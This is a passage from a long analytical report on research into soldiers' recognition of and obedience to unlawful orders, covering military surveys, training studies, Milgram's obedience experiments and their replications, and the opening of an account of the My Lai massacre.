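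The 2009 figures are higher for every offense. The Army had tested battlefield-ethics training in Iraq between the two surveys, which may have helped, but the later survey also covered different units in a much quieter phase of the war. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. In 2009, 63 percent said they would report "a unit member" for mistreating a noncombatant, but 57 percent said they would report "a buddy" for abusing one.

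Ellis asked officers whether offenses *should* be reported, whereas the soldiers were asked whether they would report them personally. It is easier to agree that someone should report a killing than to say you would do it yourself, so the officers' figures are less impressive than they look.

### Officers and lawful orders

All of these questions concern conduct that is wrong or at least suspect, so they can't measure false alarms, which requires asking about lawful orders. One survey of senior officers did ask about them. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* reports answers given between August 2020 and May 2021 by 221 students at three of the five US war colleges, which prepare lieutenant colonels and colonels for higher command. Just over 87 percent thought that senior officers can disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise order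 from a civilian leader and still be loyal to a higher good.

The 87 percent appears to come from a question that opened with a quotation from General Mark Milley, then the country's top military officer, on "disciplined disobedience". Respondents could agree or disagree but had no neutral option, which made agreement easy. They could also agree that an officer can disobey and remain loyal without planning to disobey themselves. Asked what they would do, about 15 percent were inclined to disobey an immoral order and then resign publicly or wait for dismissal. About 20 percent would take steps to undermine the order, and 35 percent would "slow-roll" it, or drag out its execution.

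The questionnaire stated that the orders were lawful, so these officers' objections were not false alarms in the strict sense. They objected on other grounds, much as Army doctrine encourages in instructing soldiers to disobey "immoral" orders. For the civilian leader, though, the effect is the same as if they had mistaken the order for an unlawful one, because it is not carried out.

In some scenarios, the officers also had good reason to doubt the questionnaire's label of the order as lawful. In one, civilian leaders stretched the definition of a combatant so that troops could kill the families of suspected terrorists. About 52 percent of the officers said they were likely or very likely to resign over it. The law of armed conflict protects civilians whatever their relatives have done, so officers who objected may have recognized that the order was unlawful. The legality was clearer in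 another scenario, in which the government ordered the military to intern American citizens who came from "high-threat countries" and the Supreme Court had ruled the policy lawful. Forty-three percent said they were likely to resign in that case, but an officer can resign without disobeying the order and may fully accept the court's ruling.

The respondents were probably not typical either. Of the roughly 1,200 students who received the questionnaire, 18.4 percent answered it, and officers with strong views on dissent had more reason to do so. The 87 percent who agreed were therefore about 16 percent of the students invited. The subject was sensitive enough that one war-college dean, fearing political reprisals, asked the researcher not to name the school.

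None of these surveys asked troops to tell unlawful orders from ordinary lawful ones in a mixed list. The Massachusetts list consisted mainly of prohibited acts, so a soldier who distrusted every order would have done well on it. The 2006 survey offers only indirect evidence about disobedience to lawful orders. Eight percent of the soldiers said that members of their unit had modified the rules of engagement (the military's orders on when and how troops may use force) to accomplish a mission, and 5 percent said that members had ignored them. Those rules are normally lawful, but the soldiers who broke them may have thought them inconvenient or dangerous, not unlawful.

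## Studies of training, peer opinion and legal advice in armies

Surveys such as those in Iraq record what troops think but not what would change their minds. A few researchers have tested what does, by telling soldiers what a lawyer or their comrades thought of an attack, or by comparing soldiers with more and less training. Most of these studies measured support for an attack, the weight soldiers gave to civilians' lives, or the misconduct they admitted. Only one, in Liberia, asked soldiers whether a particular order was legal.

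### A lawyer's warning and the unit's opinion

The researcher Andrew Bell surveyed and interviewed 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 of the Philippine army for the ICRC, and *The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018) reports the results. In one experiment, soldiers had to advise their commander whether to strike an insurgency's top bomb-maker, who was staying in a residential area. In the scenario, according to the Australian Army website The Cove, killing him would make the region much safer, and the force had taken every possible precaution but still expected civilian casualties.

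The first of four groups heard nothing more. The second learned that the unit's legal officer thought the strike would violate the law of armed conflict. The third learned that most of the unit thought the strike unethical, and the fourth learned both.

Most of the Australians who were told neither the lawyer's opinion nor the unit's favored the strike. According to The Cove, support was weaker among those who knew only the lawyer's opinion and close to neutral among those who knew only the unit's. Those who knew both opposed the strike on average, officers most clearly. Both opinions influenced officers more than other ranks. This may be because officers have more to lose, since Terry and McQuinn also found that the threat of punishment under military law influenced officers in particular.

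The lawyer's warning alone apparently did not turn the average respondent against the strike. This result shows how soldiers respond to legal advice, not how well they recognize unlawful orders, because the lawyer had already made the legal judgment for them. Respondents who still favored the strike may have accepted that it was unlawful and wanted it anyway, or thought the lawyer was wrong. The scenario left some room to disagree about proportionality because it did not say how many civilians would probably die. For the same reason, the soldiers who backed the strike without hearing from a lawyer did not necessarily overlook a violation.

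The lawyer called the strike unlawful, while the unit called it unethical, so the results don't establish that soldiers listen to their comrades more than to lawyers. The unit's opinion may have carried more weight because it came from comrades, because it came from many people, or because soldiers consider "unethical" a stronger objection than "unlawful". A version in which the unit thought the strike unlawful would have helped to separate these explanations.

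Another experiment varied how many of a soldier's peers (25, 50 or 75 percent) opposed an operation that would cause heavy civilian casualties. Peer opposition moved soldiers in both armies toward restraint, but the effect tapered off above 50 percent. Terry and McQuinn infer that trainers need to persuade only half of a unit or fewer to influence the rest. That may be optimistic, because in a real unit the other half can argue back. Terry and McQuinn also call informal norms a "double-edged sword", since loyalty to peers discourages soldiers from reporting each other.

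If comrades' opinions matter this much, researchers who survey soldiers one at a time may misjudge how those soldiers would respond as a group. A soldier who is unsure about an order may object once a few others do, or keep quiet because nobody else has spoken.

### Lawyers as teachers

Soldiers in both armies generally rated training by military legal officers poorly. They saw these officers as generalists from higher headquarters who had never been in combat. They preferred instructors who could describe dilemmas from their own experience and explain what they chose to do.

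Lack of combat experience can't be the whole explanation, because junior soldiers in the Philippines gave high ratings to civilian lawyers from the ICRC. The ICRC commissioned the study, so this finding about its own staff deserves some caution. The ratings also don't measure how much anyone learned. A soldier can remember a rule from a dull lecture, or take a lawyer's advice before a strike despite disliking that lawyer's teaching.

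Junior soldiers said that the example of the corporals and sergeants directly above them influenced them most. Terry and McQuinn therefore want these leaders to help teach the law. They also found that a mixture of briefings, discussion, case studies and field exercises worked best for getting soldiers to adopt norms of restraint, though adopting these norms is not the same as getting better at telling lawful orders from unlawful ones. Australia's Royal Military College now also trains cadets in ethics under physical stress.

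### Officer training and the weight given to civilians

In *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, Bell (2022) asked whether armies can train soldiers to adopt the norms of the law of armed conflict. In a later summary for the ICRC, Bell describes surveys of 1,126 American officer trainees in three programs. West Point, the US Military Academy, trains cadets for four years and spends the most hours on the law and ethics of war. The Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School lasts three months.

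The questions made trainees choose among military advantage, the safety of their own troops and the safety of civilians. For example, trainees had to say whether they would endanger members of their unit to limit civilian deaths. At the start of all three programs, trainees were generally ambivalent or put their own troops first. Answers changed little or not at all by the end of ROTC and Officer Candidate School. At West Point, answers shifted significantly, and cadets near the end of their training put civilians ahead of their own troops.

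The shorter programs had some effect when trainees had to choose between protecting civilians and achieving a military objective. It seems easier to persuade trainees to give up a military gain than to put their comrades in danger.

A trainee who puts the unit first has not necessarily made a legal mistake. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but it does not say exactly how much extra danger they must accept to do so. The answers therefore reflect trainees' priorities more than their knowledge of the law. In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed cadets in 12 ROTC battalions and found that Democratic-leaning cadets generally gave more weight to protecting civilians than Republican-leaning ones did. This gap would be surprising if the questions had mainly tested legal knowledge.

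The West Point result may also be partly due to who attends. Its new cadets answered much like other trainees, so the academy doesn't seem to have just admitted people who already put civilians first. But people who choose a four-year military academy and get in may be more ready to absorb its values. Bell surveyed trainees at either the beginning or the end of their training, so cadets who disliked those values may also have left before the end-of-training group was surveyed.

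A comparison group of civilian students showed no change during university, so growing older is unlikely to explain the change among West Point cadets. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of lessons on the law of war from the effect of everything else in four years at West Point. To separate them, the Army would have to vary the legal training among otherwise similar cadets.

### What veterans remembered about their leaders

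Bell also asked Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led their units. The veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of armed conflict more than officers from the other programs did. West Point graduates also appeared to emphasize ethical values and the protection of civilians more, but these two differences were not statistically significant, which Bell attributes to the sample size.

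The officers showed no statistically significant difference in how strictly they enforced other rules. Bell takes this as a sign that West Point's legal and ethical training mattered, since its graduates were not simply stricter about everything. But if the sample was too small to confirm the differences in values and civilian protection, it may also have been too small to reveal a difference in general discipline, which weakens the argument.

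The survey did find that veterans were much more likely to say their unit had made protecting civilians a priority if their leaders had told them it was "the right thing to do" or part of being an American soldier. The link remained after Bell accounted for factors such as the threat from the enemy, morale and time under fire. But each veteran described both the leader and the unit from memory, and someone proud of the unit might rate both highly.

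Conflict data don't have that problem. Terry and McQuinn cite other work by Bell suggesting that, in Iraq and Afghanistan, US units whose officers had more intensive training in restraint used less violence against civilians. If so, the training may affect conduct as well as attitudes. But it could do so without making anyone better at recognizing unlawful orders, because officers who care more about civilians may give fewer orders that endanger them.

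### Ethics training during a deployment

In 2007 an American general in Iraq ordered battlefield-ethics training for a whole division because the Army's latest survey had found about as much misconduct as its 2006 survey. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) evaluated the program in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

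The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who then taught their own subordinates, until everyone had been trained. They followed a script and used clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* to start discussions about looting, killing civilians, the rules of engagement and reporting violations. One clip was about deciding whether a child was an enemy fighter. As the article describes them, none of the clips was about an unlawful order from a superior.

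The researchers compared 397 soldiers from the brigade, surveyed three to four months into the deployment, with a new random sample surveyed about three months after the training. They invited 500 soldiers to take the second survey, and 421 agreed.

| Soldier's answer | Before training | After training | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I met ethical situations in which I didn't know how to respond | 30% | 11% | Yes |
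| I insulted or cursed noncombatants | 30% | 21% | Yes |
| I damaged private property unnecessarily | 14% | 5% | Yes |
| I hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 3% | No |
| Members of my unit modified the rules of engagement | 7% | 5% | No |
| I would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36% | 59% | Yes |
| I would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 42% | 64% | Yes |
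| Torture should be allowed to save a soldier's life | 39% | 27% | Yes |

The first row comes closest to recognition, but the researchers did not check soldiers' judgment against cases with known answers.

The study also had no untrained group for comparison, because the whole brigade received the training. Warner and colleagues argue that conduct would probably have got worse without it. In the Army's 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer admitted more misconduct and were less willing to report a comrade. The trained sample had also seen somewhat more combat than the earlier one.

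This second point may weaken the researchers' case. They asked about combat since the start of the deployment, but about misconduct only in the previous three months. About half of the first group had been attacked or ambushed after three or four months, and about half of the second group after ten months or more. None of the 15 combat experiences on the list was more than 9 percentage points more common in the second group. The later months may therefore have been calmer for this brigade, with fewer occasions to mistreat anyone.

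A calmer period is a weaker explanation for the rise in willingness to report. Soldiers may have learned from the training which answers their leaders wanted, because its script covered the earlier surveys' findings on reporting. The anonymous questionnaire and the three-month gap would have reduced this effect, but probably not removed it. The starting level of willingness is also uncertain. For the 2006 survey's question about reporting a killing, Warner and colleagues give 44 percent, while Ellis gives 55 percent.

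The study revises one finding from 2006, that soldiers with symptoms of mental illness were more likely to mistreat civilians. Soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of admitting that they had hit a civilian or damaged property needlessly. But PTSD made no difference once Warner and colleagues accounted for combat exposure and other factors, and combat exposure was the strongest predictor. Only 28 soldiers admitted such acts, so these estimates are rough.

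Teaching through the chain of command helps soldiers learn what their own leaders expect of them. It is less clearly useful against unlawful orders, because the commander who gives such an order may also have taught the class. Soldiers who learned right conduct from that commander may find it harder to believe that the order is wrong.

### An illegal order in Liberia

In April 1979 President William Tolbert of Liberia ordered soldiers to fire on a crowd protesting a proposed rise in the price of rice. The soldiers obeyed, and more than 40 people died. After the country's civil war ended in 2003, the United States rebuilt the army and taught recruits both to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders. *Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce 2022) tested what Liberian soldiers think when they can't do both. In the Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Joyce says that US policymakers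 largely ignore this conflict, and that when they do consider it, they expect soldiers to put human rights first.

Joyce's *Mixed Messages* (2021), an earlier version of the article, describes the experiment in detail. A survey firm questioned 270 soldiers, about 15 percent of the army, in December 2017. Some of them, chosen at random, heard a scenario in which business owners strike and people protest in the streets. The police are managing the situation, but the president wants to send a forceful message and calls on the army to stop the protests, and the military commander refuses.

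The soldiers then chose among three opinions: that the army should not have intervened because the order was illegal, that it should have intervened because the order was legal, or that it does not matter as long as the army follows the commander's orders and sticks together. Liberian army leaders had helped design the scenario and considered the order clearly illegal. Liberian law bars the army from law enforcement in peacetime, except as a last resort when the police cannot cope.

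Joyce was studying cohesion, the bonds that hold a military together, and used this question only to count soldiers who chose the third opinion. These soldiers may have recognized that the order was illegal and decided that unity mattered more, or may never have considered its legality. The question could have measured recognition directly, because it asked about the legality of an order and had an accepted answer. But even the share who called the order illegal would have overstated recognition, since the soldiers already knew that their commander had refused to obey it.

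Hearing the scenario made soldiers about a quarter of a point less willing, on a four-point scale, to put the people's security above the government's. They were also about twice as likely to choose the answer about sticking together as the control group was to choose a similar answer about peacekeeping. Joyce treats this second result cautiously because the two questions were worded differently.

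Among soldiers who did not hear the scenario, those with more American training supported human rights more strongly. Yet it was the American-trained soldiers whose support fell significantly when they heard about the president's order. Joyce suggests that longer service and training had made them more attached to the army as an institution, and so gave them more reason to fear that it would split. However, only 49 soldiers in the sample had no American training, and the trained soldiers had generally served longer, so the experiment can't show that the training caused the difference.

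Liberian officers told Joyce that their American trainers had prepared them to be "very bold" in objecting when a president asked for something the army should not do. American teaching elsewhere seems less clear. A Defense Department official described US advice on illegal orders from civilians as "54 different answers". Joyce would put less effort into further training and more into legal institutions that can tell soldiers which orders are lawful. In 2017 the Liberian army still had no functioning military justice system to do that.

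## Obedience experiments and what they say about soldiers

The Liberian soldiers judged an order given to someone else, whereas participants in laboratory obedience experiments receive orders themselves, and researchers can watch whether they obey. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the most famous of these experiments in 1961 and 1962 with civilian volunteers. In the best-known versions, about two-thirds of the volunteers followed an experimenter's instructions to give a man what looked like dangerous electric shocks. The experiments measured obedience directly but barely measured recognition, and psychologists still disagree about whether the people who obeyed thought they were doing wrong.

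### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first experiment. Forty men aged 20 to 50 volunteered for what they believed was a study of memory. Each met a supposed second volunteer, an accountant trained to play the part. The two drew slips to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner", but both slips had "Teacher" on them. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and gave the teacher a 45-volt sample shock.

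The teacher then tested the learner on pairs of words. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts and were labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner, who received no actual shocks, gave about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

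If the teacher balked, the experimenter gave up to four replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session stopped. If the teacher asked about injuries, the experimenter said that the shocks might be painful but caused no permanent tissue damage.

Twenty-six of the 40 men (65 percent) went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Fourteen Yale psychology students who had read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that 1.2 percent of people would go to the end. The students were guessing about other people rather than themselves, but such a large error is a reason to distrust surveys that ask troops what they would do if given an unlawful order.

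### Changes that made people obey less

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. In the one usually treated as standard, the teacher can hear the learner, who grunts at 75 volts, demands to be let out at 150 and screams at 285. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results of every version. The table gives the results most relevant to military command.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
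|---|---|---|
| Standard: learner heard from the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves and tells the teacher to carry on | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two fellow teachers press for obedience | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
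| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

These groups are small. With 40 people, the true rate for the standard version could be anywhere from about 47 to 76 percent, so the slightly higher figure under pressure to obey may be due to chance. The fall to 10 percent when peers refuse is far too large to be chance. Across the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, 43.6 percent of participants obeyed, well below the two-thirds that people usually quote.

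Obedience depended heavily on the experimenter's presence. Once he had left the room, some participants covertly refused his orders by giving weaker shocks without telling him. In another version, he called a halt although the learner wanted to continue, and all 20 participants stopped, so they were evidently not giving shocks for enjoyment.

It is harder to say why seeing peers refuse had such a large effect. It may have made participants realize that the experiment was wrong, or made it easier for them to refuse something they already thought was wrong. The peer-opinion experiments with Australian and Philippine soldiers have the same ambiguity.

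The standard 65 percent rate also depends on how Milgram designed the experiment. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article on classic experiments in social psychology, cites archival work suggesting that he adjusted the procedure repeatedly until it produced high compliance. If so, the comparisons between versions are more informative than the 65 percent, which is the result of one carefully tuned situation. A different situation might have produced 30 percent or 90.

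### Replications that stop at 150 volts

Later researchers could not repeat the whole procedure because participants in modern research must be free to leave. Miller (2009) thought the ethical controversy centered on the experimenter's challenge to that freedom, more than on the stress or the deception.

In 2009, the American psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiments. He stopped every session at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be released, because 79 percent of the people who continued past that point in Milgram's experiments went on to the end. To protect volunteers, he screened out those whom the experience might distress and told the rest three times that they could leave and keep their money. Of the 40 men and women in his main condition, 70 percent were ready to continue after the learner's demand, compared with 82.5 percent in the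 version of Milgram's experiment that he copied. If 79 percent of Burger's 70 percent had gone on to the end, the full obedience rate would have been about 55 percent, but this is a guess, because he tested no one beyond 150 volts.

Burger also had 30 participants watch another teacher refuse at 90 volts. Of these, 63 percent were still ready to continue, which is not clearly different from the 70 percent among participants who saw no one refuse. Milgram's experiment with refusing peers used two of them and measured obedience up to 450 volts. One person who objects early may reduce obedience much less than two who refuse while the victim is screaming.

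In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) tested 40 men and 40 women on a generator with only ten switches, ending at 150 volts. Seventy-two of the 80, or 90 percent, pressed the last one. This rate is higher than Burger's, but it reflects an easier standard, because the Polish team counted everyone who pressed the tenth switch, while Burger counted people who were prepared to go further. Neither replication shows how many people today would obey when the learner begins to scream or goes silent.

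### Whether the people who obeyed knew it was wrong

Milgram's own explanation was the "agentic state", in which a person comes to see himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram (1974) argued that such a person keeps his moral sense but applies it to how well he serves the authority. He worries much more about reading the word pairs clearly than about the man in the next room.

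This account allows for two kinds of obedient participant. Some left the moral question to the experimenter and may never have asked whether the shocks were wrong. Others, Milgram writes, were "totally convinced" that giving the shocks was wrong, yet they never managed to defy the experimenter openly. The second group resembles soldiers who recognize that an order is unlawful but fail to refuse it. Milgram does not say how large each group was. An agentic state is hardly needed to explain why the second group obeyed, since ordinary embarrassment might be enough. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a paper on the agentic state, lists other simple explanations, including the social norm against openly defying an authority and the tendency to continue something already begun.

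Participants' behavior suggests that many had misgivings. Milgram saw them sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh. Afterwards, they rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram's famous obedience* (Dolan, 2016) describes a study of 117 participants' recordings in which both obedient and defiant people tried to resist the experimenter. The participants' distress is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people obeyed by reflex, but it doesn't prove that they judged the shocks to be wrong, since a person may be upset by screams even if he thinks the shocks are necessary.

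The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject the agentic state in favor of "engaged followership", the view that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the science. *Shock Treatment*, which restages the experiments with actors, draws a parallel with historical research on Nazi officials, who seem to have known what they were doing and believed in it. An engaged follower sees that he is hurting someone but thinks the cause justifies it. He would count as a miss in a study of unlawful orders, because he noticed every relevant fact but still judged the order acceptable.

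Supporters of this view point out that the fourth prod, the only one that sounds like a direct order, failed. Robbins writes in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, "Participants obeyed everything except orders." This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had just resisted the other three and were therefore the most likely to refuse whatever he said next. Haslam and Reicher also found that obedience was higher in versions of the experiment where raters expected participants to identify with the experimenter. But some of those raters were social psychologists, who probably already knew Milgram's results.

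A recent study of the recordings casts doubt on engaged followership. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 sessions against the sequence of five steps the teacher had to complete for each shock: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants followed the procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4 percent of their sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for people who later refused. The obedient participants' most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was screaming, when he could not have heard it.

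Participants devoted to the science would be expected to follow the procedure more carefully. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the experiment had collapsed into violence without a purpose, and that the experimenter's silence about the broken rules helped to coerce participants. But obedient participants may have broken more rules partly because they spent longer in the part of the session where the protests grew louder and violations became much more common. The recordings also cannot show whether people rushed out of panic, forgetfulness or a wish to get it over with, as Kaposi and Sumeghy accept, and someone who believed in the research could have panicked too.

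The third explanation is that many participants did not believe the learner was being hurt. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalyzed an unpublished test from Milgram's archive and concluded that participants were "variously convinced and unconvinced" by the scenario and acted accordingly. The work built on a study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions. In these, most obedient participants justified continuing by saying that the learner was not really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019). If they were telling the truth, they had not knowingly done wrong, and they had judged the situation correctly, since the shocks were fake.

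Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris drew the opposite conclusion from Milgram's data. Their Scientific American article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, reports that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why anyone would be so upset over shocks they knew to be fake.

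Both sides depend on what people said afterwards. Someone who has just given 450 volts to a silent man has an obvious motive to say that he never thought it was dangerous. Someone who has just learned of the trick may not want to admit having suspected it, or having been fooled. The two sets of answers are also less contradictory than they seem, because the experimenter had told participants that the shocks were painful but did no lasting damage. A person could therefore believe in the pain and doubt the harm. That person resembles a soldier who obeys what Vallini calls a guiding order, trusting a superior who is wrong about the facts.

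Different explanations may apply to different participants, and the evidence fits such a mixture better than any one of the three alone. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, define obedience as involving a demand that seems immoral and a feeling of conflict about it. By that definition, a participant who saw nothing wrong was complying but not obeying. Milgram's 65 percent includes both kinds of participant, and without a measure of what each person thought as he pressed the switch, nobody can separate those who failed to see the wrong from those who knowingly did it.

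### Cadets, officers and privates in the laboratory

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar developed a method that avoids the problem of disbelief by using real shocks. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 40 first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and 40 civilian students, who took part in pairs. One participant could give the other a painful but tolerable shock, and halfway through they swapped roles. In 60 trials the participant chose freely whether to give a shock, earning five euro cents for each one. In another 60 the experimenter stood beside him and told him what to do, ordering a shock half the time.

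The researchers wanted to measure the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing one's own actions. People asked about this directly may give answers that flatter themselves, so the researchers measured it indirectly. Each key press produced a tone after a fraction of a second, and people tend to perceive this delay as shorter when they have acted voluntarily. Participants estimated the delay, and longer estimates indicated a weaker sense of agency.

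Civilians had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. The cadets showed no such difference, because their sense of agency was already low when they were free to choose. It made no difference whether the experimenter was an army captain in uniform or a civilian scientist.

A second study compared 28 new first-year cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates who had been in the army about as long as the senior cadets. Like civilians, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders, but the first-year cadets and privates did not. Caspar and colleagues suggest that military life weakens the sense of agency and that training officers to answer for their decisions restores it.

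But training seems to have restored the sense of agency mainly for free choices. Under orders, the condition that matters here, the three groups' time estimates did not differ significantly. Better evidence for an effect under orders comes from the brain's response to the tone, which the researchers used as a sign of how fully people process the results of their actions. This response was strong in senior cadets and weak in privates, with or without orders. But education can also affect it, and the senior cadets had master's degrees, while privates need only an elementary school certificate. Caspar and colleagues call their conclusions about training tentative because the study compared different people at different stages instead of following the same people through training.

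Researchers had hoped to learn whether a stronger sense of agency helps people resist illegitimate orders, but almost nobody disobeyed. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) reports only 27 refusals among about 800 volunteers, 21 of them to spare the other person. The obedience rate, near 97 percent, was higher than Milgram's, but these volunteers had much less reason to refuse. The shocks were bearable, and the other person had agreed to receive them and usually got a turn at giving them. No order was unlawful, so an officer who obeyed had not failed to recognize an unlawful order.

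In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) told participants that they were not obliged to follow instructions, in order to get more refusals. Nobody had disobeyed in pilot sessions without this reminder, apparently because people thought refusing would spoil the study. The researchers then compared 53 third- and fourth-year officer cadets with 56 civilians. Each participant heard 80 orders to shock a partner and 40 orders not to in each of two runs.

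When permitted to refuse, every cadet refused to give a shock at least once, and six refused more than 90 percent of the time. Cadets still refused less often than civilians. In the two runs, 62 and 66 percent of cadets refused at least a tenth of the time, compared with 75 and 71 percent of civilians. Five civilians, but no cadets, frequently gave shocks after being told not to. Cadets were therefore more obedient both when told to shock their partner and when told not to.

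The difference may not be due to military training. Civilians kept the money they earned from shocks, while the cadets' earnings went to charity, which gave the cadets a more respectable reason to give shocks. The cadets also came in civilian clothes, and the experimenter was not their superior. The cadets who refused most reported more guilt and sadness about the shocks. Tricoche and colleagues suggest that cadets needed an emotional push to disobey, but people who had decided the shocks were wrong would also feel worse about giving them.

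*Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), another brain-imaging study, reports that following orders reduced the sense of agency in both cadets and civilians, with no reliable difference between the groups. The study had 19 cadets and 24 civilians, according to BIAL Foundation's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025), so it could easily have missed a modest difference. It also included no privates, who follow orders most and showed weak responses in the 2020 study.

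### From the laboratory to the army

Whether the experiments apply to soldiers depends partly on what kind of authority the experimenter had. Blass (1999) considers the type of authority fundamental because it determines which real relationships the findings fit. If participants trusted the experimenter as an expert, the closest military parallel is a soldier who assumes that headquarters has better intelligence and a lawyer's approval. If they felt he had a right to command them, the parallel covers orders of every kind.

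Several differences should make soldiers more obedient than Milgram's volunteers. A volunteer could walk out without penalty and keep his $4.50, whereas a soldier who wrongly refuses an order can go to prison. Soldiers have also practiced obeying for months or years. Milgram expected an experimenter to have considerably less power than a general, because the experimenter couldn't enforce his instructions and an experiment inspires little of the urgency or dedication of war. He also didn't present the learner as an enemy, and he thought participants would have found the shocks easier to give if he had portrayed the man as a brutal criminal.

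Modern weapons and staff work make obedience easier. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell as the victim came closer, and it was highest when someone else pressed the switch. An analyst who supplies coordinates for an airstrike is in much the same position as the 37 people out of 40 who read out the word pairs while another person gave the shocks. An order to shoot a prisoner at arm's length should be harder to obey, although no experiment has tested anything close to that.

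On the other hand, soldiers learn that they must refuse some orders, and they can be tried for what they do. Participants in the laboratory had no such rule, and the experimenter told them they had to continue. The Belgian experiment suggests that telling people they may refuse can greatly reduce obedience. But those participants heard this from the person giving the orders, shortly before the orders came, whereas a soldier may have heard it from someone else in a classroom a year earlier. Even explicit permission to refuse may not be enough. Most men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, took part in a massacre after their commander had told them they could opt out.

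Soldiers may also be able to turn to someone other than the superior who gave the order. When Milgram's two experimenters disagreed, only a fifth of participants continued to the maximum shock, so a legal adviser or second commander who objects openly might stop many unlawful orders. A lawyer's warning had a smaller effect on the Australian soldiers, perhaps because the lawyer could only advise and had no authority to call off the strike. Distance from the superior should also make unlawful orders easier to resist. A patrol leader whose commander is on the radio can quietly do less than ordered, as some participants did when the experimenter had left.

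A soldier's unit could make refusing an order easier or harder. Refusal is easier when comrades also refuse. Soldiers whose comrades obey must refuse alone, then go on living with those comrades and perhaps depend on them to stay alive. Knowing the commander could also increase or reduce obedience. People might follow a trusted captain further than they followed Milgram's experimenter, who was a stranger, but they might also notice when a captain they know well gives an order that is out of character. Engaged followership predicts more obedience from soldiers who identify with their commander, but less from those who identify with a profession that forbids killing prisoners.

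These effects can't simply be added up into an obedience rate for soldiers. Nobody has measured most of them in an army, and the experiments that used soldiers involved mild shocks and no unlawful orders. Wrongdoing was also easier to recognize in Milgram's laboratory than it often is in war. His participants could hear an innocent man demanding to be released, in a place where nobody is supposed to get hurt. Soldiers work where killing is often lawful, and an order may concern a building they have never seen. Even if training made soldiers more willing than civilians to refuse orders they knew were unlawful, they could still carry out more unlawful orders because they would recognize fewer of them.

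## Killings carried out under orders at My Lai and Kafr Qassem

American soldiers at My Lai in 1968 and Israeli policemen at Kafr Qassem in 1956 killed unarmed villagers and said they had been ordered to. Both massacres led to trials at which officers had to explain what they had been told and what they had thought of it. Few other records make it possible to compare whether men recognized an order as unlawful with whether they obeyed it, in cases where the order was real and people died.

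### The briefing before My Lai

On March 15, 1968, Company C of Task Force Barker, a US Army force in South Vietnam, held a memorial service for men it had lost in the previous weeks. Afterwards its commander, Captain Ernest Medina, briefed the company on the next day's attack on My Lai and nearby hamlets. The United States Court of Military Appeals set out the conflicting accounts of what Medina told them in *United States v William L. Calley, Jr* (1973), its judgment on the appeal of one of his platoon leaders.

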